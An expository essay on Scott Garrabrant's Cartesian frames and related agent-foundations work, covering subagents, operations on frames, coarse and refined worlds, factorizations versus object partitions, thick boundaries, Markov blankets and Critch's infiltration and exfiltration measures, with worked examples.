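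The names "additive" and "multiplicative" come from how the options combine. Adding the country road to the driver's other two options gives 2 + 1 = 3, while two players with two choices each give their team 2 × 2 = 4. Garrabrant describes additive subagents as having fewer options and multiplicative subagents as having less refined options. A football player can narrow down what the team does, but her teammates determine the rest. Garrabrant calls the rest of the team her "sister". For someone who has committed to carrying an umbrella, the "brother" is the counterfactual person who committed to leaving it at home.

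Garrabrant and colleagues hope to use this in the debate over whether rational people can form irrational groups, and whether irrational people can form rational ones. In social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group preference, the individuals and the group usually rank the same alternatives. In a Cartesian frame, the group can have different options from its members. One could therefore apply a single standard, such as maximizing expected utility, to the group and to each member, but this would require adding probabilities and utilities to the frames.

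The members' frames don't determine the team's frame. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a button that rings the same bell. If Ann presses hers, the bell rings. If she doesn't, it rings only if Ben presses his. Her matrix therefore has the rows (ring, ring) and (ring, silence), and Ben's is the same. If Carol gets a third button, Ann's and Ben's matrices stay the same after we remove duplicate columns. But Ann and Ben together can no longer guarantee silence by leaving their buttons alone, because Carol might press hers.

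Nor is a subagent always weaker than the agent it belongs to. Suppose a couple can take the highway, worth 5, or the country road, worth 6, and nothing else matters. As a team they have two rows and one column. One of them is driving, and can choose either road or let the passenger decide:

| | passenger prefers highway | passenger prefers country |
|---|---|---|
| highway | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 |
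| let the passenger decide | 5 | 6 |

The driver is a multiplicative subagent of the couple. But if the driver commits to not delegating, the third row disappears and the two columns become identical, which leaves the couple's frame. So the couple is also an additive subagent of the driver, although the two frames are not equivalent. The term "subagent" therefore covers more than the relation of a part to a whole.

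### The decomposition theorem

Every subagent relation combines a commitment with membership in a team:

**Theorem.** C₀ ◁ C₁ if and only if there is a frame C₂ such that C₀ ◁× C₂ ◁₊ C₁.

Suppose C₀ ◁ C₁. By the currying definition, there is a frame M over the options of C₁ such that C₀ is equivalent to C₁°(M). Some options of C₁ may never appear in M, because no combination of choices by the player and her teammates leads to them. Let C₂ be C₁ with the rows for those options removed, so C₂ ◁₊ C₁. Then M is also a frame over the options of C₂, and every one of those options appears in M. Removing unused rows does not change the combined frame, so C₀ is equivalent to C₂°(M), and therefore C₀ ◁× C₂.

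The converse is quick. Additive and multiplicative subagents are both subagents, and the relation is transitive.

Garrabrant's example is a group of children deciding whether to play baseball or football against another group. If they choose football, the football team is an additive subagent of the undecided group, and Alice the football player is a multiplicative subagent of that team. Alice the baseball player would need a different frame because her options and environment would be different. In this example C₂ is an actual football team, but the theorem only guarantees that some matrix can serve as C₂. Garrabrant acknowledges that the factorization may be less natural in other cases.

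### Committing and assuming

Garrabrant and colleagues define four operations for building one frame from another. Two delete possibilities, and the other two move choices between the agent and the environment.

| Operation | What one specifies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Committing | a subset of the agent's options | deletes the other rows |
| Assuming | a subset of the environment's possibilities | deletes the other columns |
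| Externalizing | a partition of the agent's options | moves part of the agent's choice into the environment |
| Internalizing | a partition of the environment's possibilities | moves part of what the environment determines into the agent |

The partitions in this table group rows or columns of a matrix, rather than objects or worlds.

Assuming there is no meteor deletes the meteor column, and with it the one world that all the rows shared. The "umbrella" row is then {ur, us} and the "no umbrella" row is {nr, ns}, so the agent regains control over whether it has an umbrella.

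Deleting columns can never reduce an agent's control, because a row that lies entirely inside or entirely outside a property S stays that way after losing some cells. Deleting rows can never add control, and it can remove control if it deletes the only row that ensured S or the only one that prevented it.

Assumptions can also settle a decision. With the rain column included, each of the driver's first two roads is worse than the other in some weather. Assuming no rain leaves the seaside road with values of 5 and 7 and the highway with 5 and 5, so the seaside road is never worse. But while an agent can keep a commitment by its own effort, it can't prevent rain by assuming there won't be any. The conclusion that an agent controls its umbrella therefore depends on there being no meteor.

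### Moving a choice across the line

Let the first two of the three switches, r₁ and r₂, form a team, with r₃ as their environment. X, Y and Z are the sets of states of r₁, r₂ and r₃, and f: X × Y × Z → W combines the three states into a world, so f(1, 0, 1) = 101. The team's frame is (X × Y, Z):

| r₁ and r₂ | r₃ off | r₃ on |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 |
| 01 | 010 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 | 101 |
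| 11 | 110 | 111 |

Now move r₂ into the environment. The agent X × Y facing Z becomes the agent X facing Y × Z, which gives back the matrix for r₁ alone:

| r₁ | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 |
| on | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |

The function f and its eight worlds are the same as before, but its inputs are now grouped as x against (y, z) instead of (x, y) against z. Just as the new agent X is a multiplicative subagent of the old agent X × Y, the old environment Z is a multiplicative subagent of the new environment Y × Z.

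The team controls r₁, r₂ and whether the two match, but the agent r₁ controls only its own state. So what an agent controls still depends on where the line is. Garrabrant's hope of reducing that dependence has not been fulfilled, but the theory does provide a way to calculate one placement from another.

That calculation was easy because the team's options came as pairs. A plan for a whole chess game need not come divided into a first move and everything else. The general operation therefore starts from a frame C = (A, E, ·) and any partition B of its options. Let A/B be the set of functions q that choose one option from each group, so that q(b) ∈ b for every group b in B. Then:

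External^B(C) = (A/B, B × E, ⋆), where q ⋆ (b, e) = q(b) · e.

The environment now determines the group, and the agent must choose in advance an option for each group it might get. In another version the roles are reversed, so the agent chooses the group b and the environment supplies q.

For the team of switches, group the four options by the state of r₁, into {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A function q chooses a state of r₂ for each state of r₁, so there are four of them. The columns give the states of r₁ and r₃:

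| r₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always off | 000 | 001 | 100 | 101 |
| always on | 010 | 011 | 110 | 111 |
| same as r₁ | 000 | 001 | 110 | 111 |
| opposite of r₁ | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 |

This has the same structure as the umbrella with a forecast. The remaining agent, r₂, observes r₁ because it has a row for every combination of responses. If we had regrouped the inputs of f with Y as the agent and X × Z as the environment, r₂ would have only the first two rows and could not observe r₁. Both frames are multiplicative subagents of the same team, so the team's matrix doesn't determine whether one member observes the other.

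Externalizing Alice's first move solves the problem with her second. We group her plans for the whole game by their first move and externalize that choice. Each column now specifies her first move and Bob's strategy, which together determine his reply. Alice can still choose any combination of continuations, so she can condition on that reply. Bob's first move is observable in the new frame, although it was not in the frame for the whole game.

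The definition allows any grouping of the team's options. For example, one could group them by whether the two switches match, into {00, 11} and {01, 10}. Externalizing this grouping would move the choice between matching and not matching, which depends on both switches, from the agent to the environment.

Internalizing works the same way in the other direction. For a partition F of the environment's possibilities, let E/F be the set of functions q that choose one possibility from each group. Then:

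Internal^F(C) = (F × A, E/F, ⋆), where (f, a) ⋆ q = a · q(f).

The agent chooses a group f as well as its old option a, and the environment supplies the remaining details for whichever group the agent chooses.

Garrabrant and colleagues introduce internalizing as the inverse of externalizing, but moving a choice out and back again need not restore the original matrix. If r₁ starts as the agent facing the other two switches, internalizing r₂ gives the agent four rows again, one for each state of r₁ and r₂. But the environment has four columns, because r₃ can be always off, always on, the same as r₂, or the opposite of r₂. The original team of r₁ and r₂ faced only the first two. While r₂ and r₃ were both in the environment, the matrix didn't specify whether r₃ could respond to r₂, so internalizing allows for the possibility that it can.

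### Coarser and finer worlds

So far W has stayed fixed. Changing its level of detail can also make two frames look alike or different, even when the line between agent and environment hasn't moved.

When V is a less detailed set of worlds than W, a function p: W → V can send each detailed world to the coarse world that contains it. If every member of V comes from at least one member of W, Garrabrant and colleagues call V a *coarse version* of W, and W a *refined version* of V. They write p°(C) for the coarsened version of a frame C, which keeps C's options and environments but replaces each world w in the matrix with p(w).

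In one example, an agent chooses a snack. The worlds are a (apple), o (orange) and c (chocolate). The columns list which snacks are available, and the agent can ask for chocolate or not.

| | orange | apple | orange, chocolate | apple, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | o | a | c | c |
| don't ask | o | a | o | a |

The agent likes both fruits equally and prefers chocolate, so let V = {2, 3}, with p(a) = p(o) = 2 and p(c) = 3. The rows become (2, 2, 3, 3) and (2, 2, 2, 2). After we remove duplicate columns, we have:

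| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| ask for chocolate | 2 | 3 |
| don't ask | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has disappeared, and it is easy to see that asking for chocolate is never worse.

Coarsening is related to the statistician Leonard Savage's problem of "small worlds". People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in a simplified description may not be the best in a more detailed one. Garrabrant and colleagues offer frames as a way to state and study this problem, but p° alone does not guarantee that the best act stays the same. Coarsening works in the snack example because V records everything the agent cares about. If chocolate also kept the agent awake all night, asking for it would still rank highest under a V that recorded only taste.

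Going from coarse to fine is harder, because the coarse world 2 could be an apple or an orange. The construction for subagents can be reused, with coarse worlds in place of team options. The environment now also chooses which detailed world each coarse world becomes. Here 2 can become an apple or an orange, and 3 can only become chocolate, so the environment has two choices. Two columns times two choices gives four columns, the same four as in the original snack matrix.

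Refining recovers the original frame because the environment chose the fruit in that frame. Suppose instead that the agent chose the fruit and the environment determined only whether chocolate was available. With duplicates removed, the coarse matrix would be the same two-by-two table, and refining it would assign the choice of fruit to the environment. A coarse frame can therefore lose the information about whether the agent or the environment determined a detail, and this method of refining assigns every lost detail to the environment.

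### Observation depends on the level of detail

Coarsening doesn't change whether an agent can ensure or control a property, as long as the property can be expressed at both levels. An agent that observes a property in a detailed frame also observes the corresponding property in any coarse version, but Garrabrant shows in *Functors and Coarse Worlds* that an agent can observe a property in a coarse version without observing the corresponding one in the detailed frame.

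His example is an AI that receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Computing the answer uses a lot of energy and makes the machine hot. The AI can also answer without computing, and either stay cool or waste energy and get hot anyway. Each world is labeled with three letters: P or N for whether the number is prime, A or I for whether the answer is accurate or inaccurate, and H or C for whether the machine is hot or cool.

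| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| compute, answer correctly | PAH | NAH |
| compute, answer incorrectly | PIH | NIH |
| say "prime" without thinking | PAC | NIC |
| say "not prime" without thinking | PIC | NAC |
| waste energy, say "prime" | PAH | NIH |
| waste energy, say "not prime" | PIH | NAH |

If we delete the third letter, which records heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them. The four remaining rows cover every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers for primes and for other numbers, so the AI observes whether the number is prime.

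With heat included, it doesn't. The conditional policy "if the number is prime, say 'prime' without thinking; otherwise say 'not prime' without thinking" would need the row PAC and NAC, which means answering correctly every time while staying cool. No such row exists, because the machine has to compute to be right about both kinds of number, and computing makes it hot.

The definition requires a conditional policy to lead to the same world as the unconditional policy it imitates. If an agent has to act to learn a fact, whether it can meet this requirement depends on whether W includes traces of that action. In the umbrella example, if the agent had to look out of the window to learn the weather, and W recorded whether it had looked, then taking the umbrella after looking would lead to a different world from taking it without looking. Rain would no longer be observable, even if the agent looked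 every morning and never got wet.

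## Grouping objects versus factoring states

A frame's matrix has a row for each of the agent's options, but it doesn't specify where in the world the agent is. People ordinarily identify something by listing what it is made of, such as the atoms that make up the United States or Canada. *Boundaries vs Frames* compares such lists with factorizations of the state space. Garrabrant usually prefers factorizations, partly because every division of a world's objects gives a factorization of its states, while most factorizations don't come from any division of the objects.

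### From a list of objects to a product of states

Suppose a railway crossing has a signal that can be red, yellow or green, a gate that can be up or down, and a bell that can be ringing or silent. The object space R contains these three objects, and the state space S contains 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states. The gate and the bell are inside the agent, and the signal is outside it. This partition of objects becomes a factorization of states in four steps.

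1. Multiply the state sets of the objects inside. The gate and the bell have 2 × 2 = 4 joint states, which form A.
2. Do the same for the objects outside. The signal is alone there, so E has three members.
3. Combine any member of A with any member of E. Every object is on exactly one side, so it gets exactly one state, and the result is a single member of S.
4. Go back the other way. Any member of S fixes what the gate and bell are doing and what the signal is doing, so it comes from exactly one pair.

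Hence S = A × E, and 12 = 4 × 3. The same steps work for any R = a ⊔ e, where A is the product of the state sets of the objects in a, and E is the product for those in e. But they require S to contain every combination of object states. If some mechanism prevented the bell from ringing while the gate was up, step 3 would produce states that S doesn't contain.

In the object picture, the environment is what remains after removing the agent from the world. In the state picture, Garrabrant describes getting the environment by *quotienting out* the agent's states, which means treating two world states as the same if they differ only in the agent's state. At the crossing, this sorts the twelve world states into three groups of four, one for each signal color.

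### Whether two switches differ

The converse fails even in a world of two switches, x and y, where 10 means x is on and y is off. Let the agent's state be whether the switches differ and the environment's state be y.

| | y off | y on |
|---|---|---|
| same | 00 | 11 |
| different | 10 | 01 |

All four states appear exactly once, so this is a factorization. But it doesn't match any grouping of the switches. The only grouping with a switch on each side separates x from y, and the position of a single switch doesn't determine whether the two differ.

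This agent and environment behave oddly if we think of them as objects. When the environment changes from "y off" to "y on" and the agent stays at "same", the world goes from 00 to 11, so both switches flip.

*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines factorization in a way that makes such cases easy to list. Each factor is a partition of the states (not of the objects) into at least two groups. A set of factors is a factorization if, whenever one picks a group from each factor, exactly one state lies in all the chosen groups. A set of four states has four factorizations. One is trivial, with a single factor that puts every state in its own group. The other three pair x with y, x with "differ", and y with "differ".

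Nothing about the four states makes x more basic than "differ". If someone had started with "differ" and y as the two objects, x would look contrived, since it is on exactly when one of them is on and the other is off. Garrabrant gives the same construction with a symbol that is 0 or 1 and blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, he calls the symbol "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1, and "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. He wants a theory in which color and number are better concepts than bleen and grue, and he looks for the reason in probabilities.

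So the converse fails relative to a particular list of objects. Anyone can make a given factorization follow the objects by declaring its factors to be the objects, and whether supplying a list in advance already assumes the answer is a separate dispute. No single list can accommodate all three pairings. Four states allow only two factors with two groups each, so x, y and "differ" can't all be objects, or groups of objects, on the same list.

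Garrabrant counts this in favor of factoring. In *Boundaries vs Frames* he expects people to want to reason with several frames at once, without one underlying factorization that refines them all. He describes this as a major change of mind from a year earlier, when his work on finite factored sets was largely an attempt to find the one true factorization.

### Three in 840

With three switches the gap is already large. Consider every way to factor the eight states into an agent with two states and an environment with four. Each one amounts to arranging the eight states in a grid with two rows and four columns. There are 8! = 40,320 arrangements, but swapping the rows or reordering the columns only changes the labels, so the number of distinct factorizations is

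8! / (2! · 4!) = 40,320 / 48 = 840.

Only three of these 840 factorizations follow the switches, with r₁, r₂ or r₃ as the agent and the other two as the environment. The figure of 840 comes from arithmetic rather than a published result, but it is consistent with Garrabrant's total of 1,681 factorizations of an eight-element set. That total consists of one trivial factorization, these 840, and another 840 that have three factors with two groups each.

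The next table compares the number of ways to group the switches, into any number of groups, with the number of factorizations of their states. The figures in the last column are from Garrabrant, and the rest come from arithmetic.

| Switches | States | Groupings of switches | Factorizations of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 1,681 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 181,880,899,201 |

These numbers measure only what each language can express, and most of the agents that factoring adds are arbitrary. A typical agent among the other 837 is in one state when the world is 000, 011, 100 or 110 and in its other state otherwise. A box of gas in thermal equilibrium also has factorizations. A reader who replied to *Boundaries vs Frames* remarked that nobody would want a theory of agents to apply to such a gas, though a general language for describing worlds should be able to handle it.

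The 840 factorizations are the product of 35 possible agents and 24 possible environments for each. Eight states can be sorted into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each way is a candidate for a two-state agent. Even if the agent is fixed as r₁, "the other two switches" is only one of its 24 possible environments. Removing some objects from a collection leaves a single remainder, but choosing an agent doesn't determine the environment, so a factorization has to specify both.

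The choice of environment changes what would happen if the agent acted differently. In the world of two switches, suppose the agent is x and both switches are off. If the environment is y, then y stays off when x is turned on, which leads to 10. If the environment is whether the switches differ, they still match when x is turned on, which leads to 11.

### Partitions, factorizations and frames

An object partition, a state factorization and a Cartesian frame are easy to confuse, partly because of how Garrabrant uses the terms. In *Boundaries vs Frames* he calls S = A × E a Cartesian frame, although his 2020 definition is much broader.

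| | What it divides | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Object partition, R = a ⊔ e | the list of objects | every object is on exactly one side |
| State factorization, S = A × E | the set of states | every pair gives one state, and every state comes from one pair |
| Cartesian frame, A × E → W | nothing directly; it maps pairs to worlds | every pair gives one world, but worlds may repeat or be missing |

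The umbrella examples show how the last two rows differ. When the agent knows nothing about the weather, it has two options and there are two possible environments. Each of the four option-environment pairs gives a different one of the four worlds, so the frame is also a factorization of W. If the umbrella and the weather are the objects, the frame comes from an object partition too.

When the agent sees the weather first, it has four options. Four options and two kinds of weather make eight pairs but only four worlds. Each world appears twice, so the frame doesn't factor W. For example, the agent ends up with an umbrella in the rain if it always carries one, and also if it carries one exactly when it rains. Adding the meteor gives twelve pairs for five worlds. A set of five worlds has only the trivial factorization, as does the set of seven worlds under the fuse.

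The repeats are there because the agent can make observations. In a state factorization, an agent with at least two options can observe only the two trivial properties. Suppose it could observe rain. Then for any two different options a₀ and a₁, there would have to be an option a that gives the same world as a₀ when it rains and the same world as a₁ when it doesn't. But in a factorization no world comes from two different pairs, so matching a₀ in the rain means a is a₀, and matching a₁ when it's dry means a is a₁. This is impossible because a₀ and a₁ are different.

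Every agent picked out by a list of objects is therefore blind in this sense if its options are the states of those objects. One could restore the factorization by including the agent's plan in each world, which would give eight worlds for the eight pairs. But then the agent would no longer observe the weather, for the same reason that the computer didn't observe whether a number was prime when its worlds included its temperature. This seems to me a stronger argument for the looser definition than the count of 840, at least for representing an agent that looks before it acts.

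The two notions are still closely related, because any frame is a factorization of the set of pairs A × E, together with a function from the pairs to W. Garrabrant similarly says that a set with two factors and a function from it to W is in effect a Cartesian frame over W, except that it doesn't specify which factor is the agent.

### Things that aren't made of particular atoms

Grouping objects into agent and environment becomes difficult once the agent moves. If an animal is in one of two cells, left or right, and is either awake or asleep, there are four possible worlds. Each cell has three states (empty, awake animal, sleeping animal), which makes nine pairs, but five of those never occur. Neither cell is the animal, and assigning both cells to the agent leaves no environment. But the four worlds factor exactly into the animal's state (awake or asleep) and its location (left or right).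 *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (2025), a post about finding agents in raw data, raises the same difficulty and suggests looking for features that stay constant as the agent moves.

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant writes that one can borrow the factorization that the physical world seems to provide for a physical organism, but not for a gene, a meme (an idea that spreads from person to person) or an algorithm. A gene has copies in many bodies, and an algorithm can run on any number of machines. He calls such things informational organisms, and describes decision theory as partly the work of extending concepts that people understand for physical organisms to informational ones.

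Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, reaches a similar view of algorithms through functional decision theory, which says an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of everything in the world that computes the same function it does. The agent's boundary then includes everything that computes that function. Critch thinks this only moves the problem to an abstract space of algorithms, where one still has to separate an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internals from everything else.

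The last of Garrabrant's cases is a physical organism that its environment predicts, and here the two switches are enough to show what is at stake. In Newcomb's problem, let x be whether the person takes one box or both, and let y be what the predictor expected. Listing the person and the prediction as separate objects leads to this matrix:

| | predicted one box | predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
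| take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more in each column. Now keep the same agent, x, but let the environment be whether the prediction and the choice differ, that is, whether the predictor is wrong:

| | predictor right | predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| take one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Both matrices factor the same four worlds. In the second, taking one box is far better if the predictor is right, which is how one-boxers tend to see their situation. No grouping of the two objects gives that matrix, so a theory that could only group objects would exclude it before anyone argued about which matrix to use. Being able to write the second matrix down doesn't show that it is the one to use, and two-boxers will reply that the money is already either in the box or not.

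The case for genes and memes is less developed. Garrabrant predicts that informational organisms will become more powerful relative to physical ones, so frames built around them will be more predictive. But he gives no worked factorization, and it's not obvious that one exists. Suppose the agent's state is which variant of a gene is present. If some copies have mutated and others haven't, "the variant" has no single value, and the product A × E leaves those worlds out. A Cartesian frame can omit them and still describe the rest, but a strict factorization is possible only if they are first removed from S.

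### Parts and factors

In his reply to *Boundaries vs Frames*, Critch agreed with the distinction but not with the names "boundary" and "frame". He wanted the word "boundary" to also cover boundaries that don't run through physical space, such as social ones. Describing social boundaries particle by particle is hopeless, but he thinks that in a more abstract space they are often Markov blankets, which are sets of variables whose values, once known, make the inside and the outside independent.

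He also complained that Garrabrant used four words (partition, boundary, factorization and frame) for two ideas. He proposed using *parts* and *partitions* for objects, and *factors* and *factorizations* for states, so R = a ⊔ e would be a Cartesian partition and S = A × E a Cartesian factorization. "Boundary" could then be used in either setting. A boundary with contents of its own is a boundary part b in v ⊔ b ⊔ e or a boundary factor B in V × B × E, where v and V are the interior.

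Garrabrant agreed completely. He said he wasn't happy with any of the language in his post and would mostly say "boundary" for both. Critch also suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations". Garrabrant declined because he saw little benefit and cared more about developing finite factored sets. The new name would also have been misleading, since the frame of an agent that sees the weather doesn't factor its worlds.

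The two were closer in substance than their dispute over wording might suggest. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* divides the state of the world into an interior, a boundary and an environment, and assumes that the division is one-to-one, "accounting for everything that matters and not double-counting anything". Critch adds that these pieces need not be distinct regions of space. This is a state factorization, even though he illustrates it with a picture of regions. In a comment on Critch's post, Garrabrant still objected that it describes the pieces as sets of nodes in a diagram, when he would rather describe them as features of the world.

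The same disagreement came up later in the discussion of *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, where one commenter distinguished a blanket made of particular nodes from a blanket that can be any random variable. Not everyone reserves "part" for groups of objects. *Behavioral Mereology* (Fong, Myers and Spivak, 2019) proposes dividing a whole into parts by grouping regularities in its behavior, which sounds more like Critch's factors. After an April 2024 workshop on mathematical boundaries, Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* reported that participants were still negotiating the meaning of "system", and listed "part" and "state space" among the ideas that still needed a precise definition.

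### What lists of objects do better

Object partitions are still useful because they are short to write down. To divide 300 switches into an agent and an environment, one labels each switch "inside" or "outside". The switches' state space has 2³⁰⁰ members, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. A few factorizations of that space have brief descriptions, such as those built from whether two switches differ, but most could only be written out as a table too large to store.

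A list of objects is also easy to check. If every object appears once, and S contains every combination of object states, the four steps guarantee a factorization. Moving one object between the agent and the environment gives another factorization. A factorization proposed without such a list needs its own proof, and some plausible ones fail. For example, suppose the agent's state is whether x and y are both on, and the environment's state is whether y is on. No state in S matches "both on" and "y off", while two states, 00 and 10, match "not both on" and "y off".

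A list of an agent's objects also helps people find the agent. Someone who wants to repair an agent, move it or switch it off has to touch some objects and leave others alone. Even if the agent is the feature "differ", meaning whether switches x and y differ, changing it while keeping y fixed requires flipping x, so in practice it has to be reached through the switches. Two people with the same list can also inspect the objects to check whether they mean the same thing, which is harder with two descriptions of an abstract feature.

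Some objects don't fit a strict partition, though, because it puts each object in exactly one group. Garrabrant points out that even with the United States and Canada, some atoms are on the border, and one could assign them to both countries or to neither.

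## Boundaries that inside and outside share

In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant calls a boundary *thin* if it puts everything on exactly one side. He considers this the simplest kind of boundary because it "isn't actually there", with nothing between inside and outside. A state factorization is thin because the agent's state and the environment's state have no part in common. Atoms on a national border don't fit a thin boundary because they aren't on exactly one side.

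A thin boundary between an agent and its environment is an idealization. A living cell and its surroundings affect each other mostly through the cell's membrane. Fluid presses on the membrane from outside and the cell's machinery works on it from inside, so its state depends on both. A thin boundary can include the membrane in the cell or leave it out, but it can't represent the membrane as the place where the cell and its surroundings meet.

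### Thick boundaries and thick frames

Garrabrant's alternative lets the inside and the outside overlap. If a is the set of objects inside and e is the set of objects outside, the *thick boundary* is their overlap, a ∩ e. His example is a region of the plane, such as a disk that includes its edge. The environment is the edge and everything beyond it, so the overlap is a circle. Garrabrant likes to count the circle as part of both sides, though he notes that one could instead exclude it from both.

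For states, suppose that every point of the plane has a temperature and that temperature varies continuously. The agent's state gives a temperature for each point of the disk, and the environment's state gives one for each point outside. Both include the circle, so they must agree there. An agent state with the circle at 20 degrees and an environment state with the circle at 5 degrees don't fit together into any world. S is therefore no longer A × E. Garrabrant replaces the product with a sum of products:

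S = Σ (A|f) × (E|f), summed over every f in B.

Here B is the set of states of the boundary, A|f is the set of agent states that match f on the boundary, and E|f is the set of environment states that match it. Once we fix the temperatures on the circle, any way of filling in the disk goes with any way of filling in the rest. Garrabrant calls this a *thick frame*. The inside and the outside are independent given the part they share, where "independent" refers to which combinations are possible and not to their probabilities. (His own term is "conditionally orthogonal", which he borrows loosely from his work on finite factored sets.)

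Three switches, v, b and e, are enough to show how the sum works. The agent is (v, b) and the environment is (b, e), so each has four states and there are sixteen pairs. Each cell below gives the states of v, b and e in that order, or a dash if the agent and environment have different states for b.

| agent (v, b) | environment 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 | 001 | – | – |
| 10 | 100 | 101 | – | – |
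| 01 | – | – | 010 | 011 |
| 11 | – | – | 110 | 111 |

Eight of the sixteen pairs are consistent. They form two blocks, one for each state of b, and each block is an ordinary 2 × 2 factorization. The whole matrix is not a Cartesian frame, because a frame needs a world in every cell.

In this world we could avoid the dashes by giving b to one side. The agent (v, b) against the environment e is a thin boundary with 4 × 2 states, and v against (b, e) is another with 2 × 4. These boundaries are possible only because all eight combinations of the switches can occur. If b is a main switch, so that v and e can be on only while b is on, five states remain: 000, 010, 011, 110 and 111. Five is prime, so only the trivial factorization is left, and no thin boundary separates an agent from an environment. The thick frame still works because each side has one state when b is off and two when b is on, giving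 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 states in total.

A thin frame is one whose boundary contains nothing. The boundary then has only one possible state, so the sum has a single term, A × E.

The shared part need not look like a surface. Garrabrant suggests that the history of an agent's development might be part of its boundary, since the boundary is whatever makes the agent independent of its environment. For example, two people who grew up in the same village know many of the same songs. Only their shared past explains this overlap, which remains even if we fix what each of them sees and hears today.

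### Markov blankets

The same idea has a longer history in statistics. Suppose switch b is on half the time, and v and e each match b nine times in ten, independently of each other. All eight states can still occur, so v and e don't restrict each other, but they do carry information about each other. Before we look at e, the probability that v is on is 0.5. If we see that e is on, b is probably on too, and the probability for v rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If we then see that b is on, the probability for v is 0.9, whether e is on or off.

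Knowing b makes v and e statistically independent, so b is a *Markov blanket* between them. In general, a set of variables is a blanket if

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and arrows showing which variables depend directly on which. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) explain it with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar or a neighbor's cat can cause motion in the house. Motion or a surge in the electricity supply can set off the alarm. Two neighbors, Gloria and John, have promised to phone if they hear the alarm, but John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent.

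In a Bayesian network, the blanket of a node consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. The blanket of John's call is therefore the alarm and his tinnitus. Someone who knows about both can estimate whether John will phone, and hearing about the cat would not change the estimate. The blanket of the motion contains the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. The surge is included because it, like the motion, can set off the alarm. If we know the alarm has gone off, learning that there was a surge makes motion a less likely explanation.

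### Critch's directed blanket

Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* adapts the blanket to living systems, by which he means anything from a cell to a nation. He represents the world as a sequence of states W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in which each state depends only on the one before. Each state divides into four components:

- V, the *viscera*, is the interior of the system.
- A, the *active boundary*, is the part of the boundary that the viscera mainly control, such as a hand.
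- P, the *passive boundary*, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as a retina.
- E is the environment.

Critch uses A for only the active part of the boundary, whereas in a Cartesian frame A is the agent's set of options. The frame's agent corresponds to Critch's V, A and P together.

From one step to the next, the environment (E) may directly affect the passive boundary (P), P may affect the viscera (V), V may affect the active boundary (A), and A may affect E. In a perfect boundary, E has no direct effect on V or A, and V has no direct effect on P or E. Critch expects real boundaries to satisfy this only approximately, so he measures how far they fall short.

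His unit is the bit. The *conditional mutual information* Mut(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that learning Y would tell us about X if we already knew Z. It is zero when X and Y are independent given Z. Critch defines two leaks with it:

Infiltration = Agg Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | (Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ))

Exfiltration = Agg Mut((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | (Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ))

Agg is any way of combining the values for all time steps t, such as an average or a maximum. Infiltration is how much the present environment reveals about the next state of the viscera and active boundary to someone who already knows the present state of the whole system. Exfiltration is how much the viscera reveals about what happens outside, beyond what the boundary reveals.

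For example, let the environment toss a fair coin at every step, and suppose the result reaches the viscera at the next step without passing through the boundary, with an error rate of 11%. Nothing else in the system reveals the toss. A fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and an 11% chance of error leaves

−0.11 log₂ 0.11 − 0.89 log₂ 0.89 ≈ 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.50 bits

of it unresolved. The infiltration is therefore 1 − 0.50, or about half a bit per step. It may seem odd that a copy that is right 89% of the time carries only half the information, but a blind guess would already be right 50% of the time. With no errors the leak would be one bit, and with an error rate of 50% it would be zero.

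If the coin shows on the passive boundary first and the viscera copy it from there one step later, the viscera receive just as much information as before, but infiltration is zero because Vₜ₊₁ depends on Pₜ and not on Eₜ. Seeing and hearing are therefore not leaks, since a leak is an influence that bypasses the senses, as when radiation damages a brain or a computer's power consumption reveals the password it is checking.

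Garrabrant connects the two directions with familiar ideas. Keeping information inside protects the system's privacy, and keeping outside features from controlling the inside protects its free will. Critch doesn't treat every crossing as a violation, though. He imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. If each opens up as a result of its own decision-making, information crosses but neither has violated the other. (His full definition also requires the system to make decisions that keep its boundary going.)

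Both measures depend on what is uncertain as well as on how the system is built. If the coin always landed heads, copying it inward would leak nothing, however large the gap in the boundary. The choice of Agg also matters. If a boundary leaks half a bit once in a thousand steps, its infiltration is 0.0005 bits when Agg is the average and 0.5 bits when Agg is the maximum. The number of bits doesn't measure harm, because a single bit could be the signal that switches off a pacemaker.

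### What Garrabrant would change

Garrabrant warmly praised Critch's post in a comment and then listed several disagreements. He later explained that by "wrong" he meant only that he wished the model were slightly different. He also said he mostly didn't know how to carry out his own recommendations.

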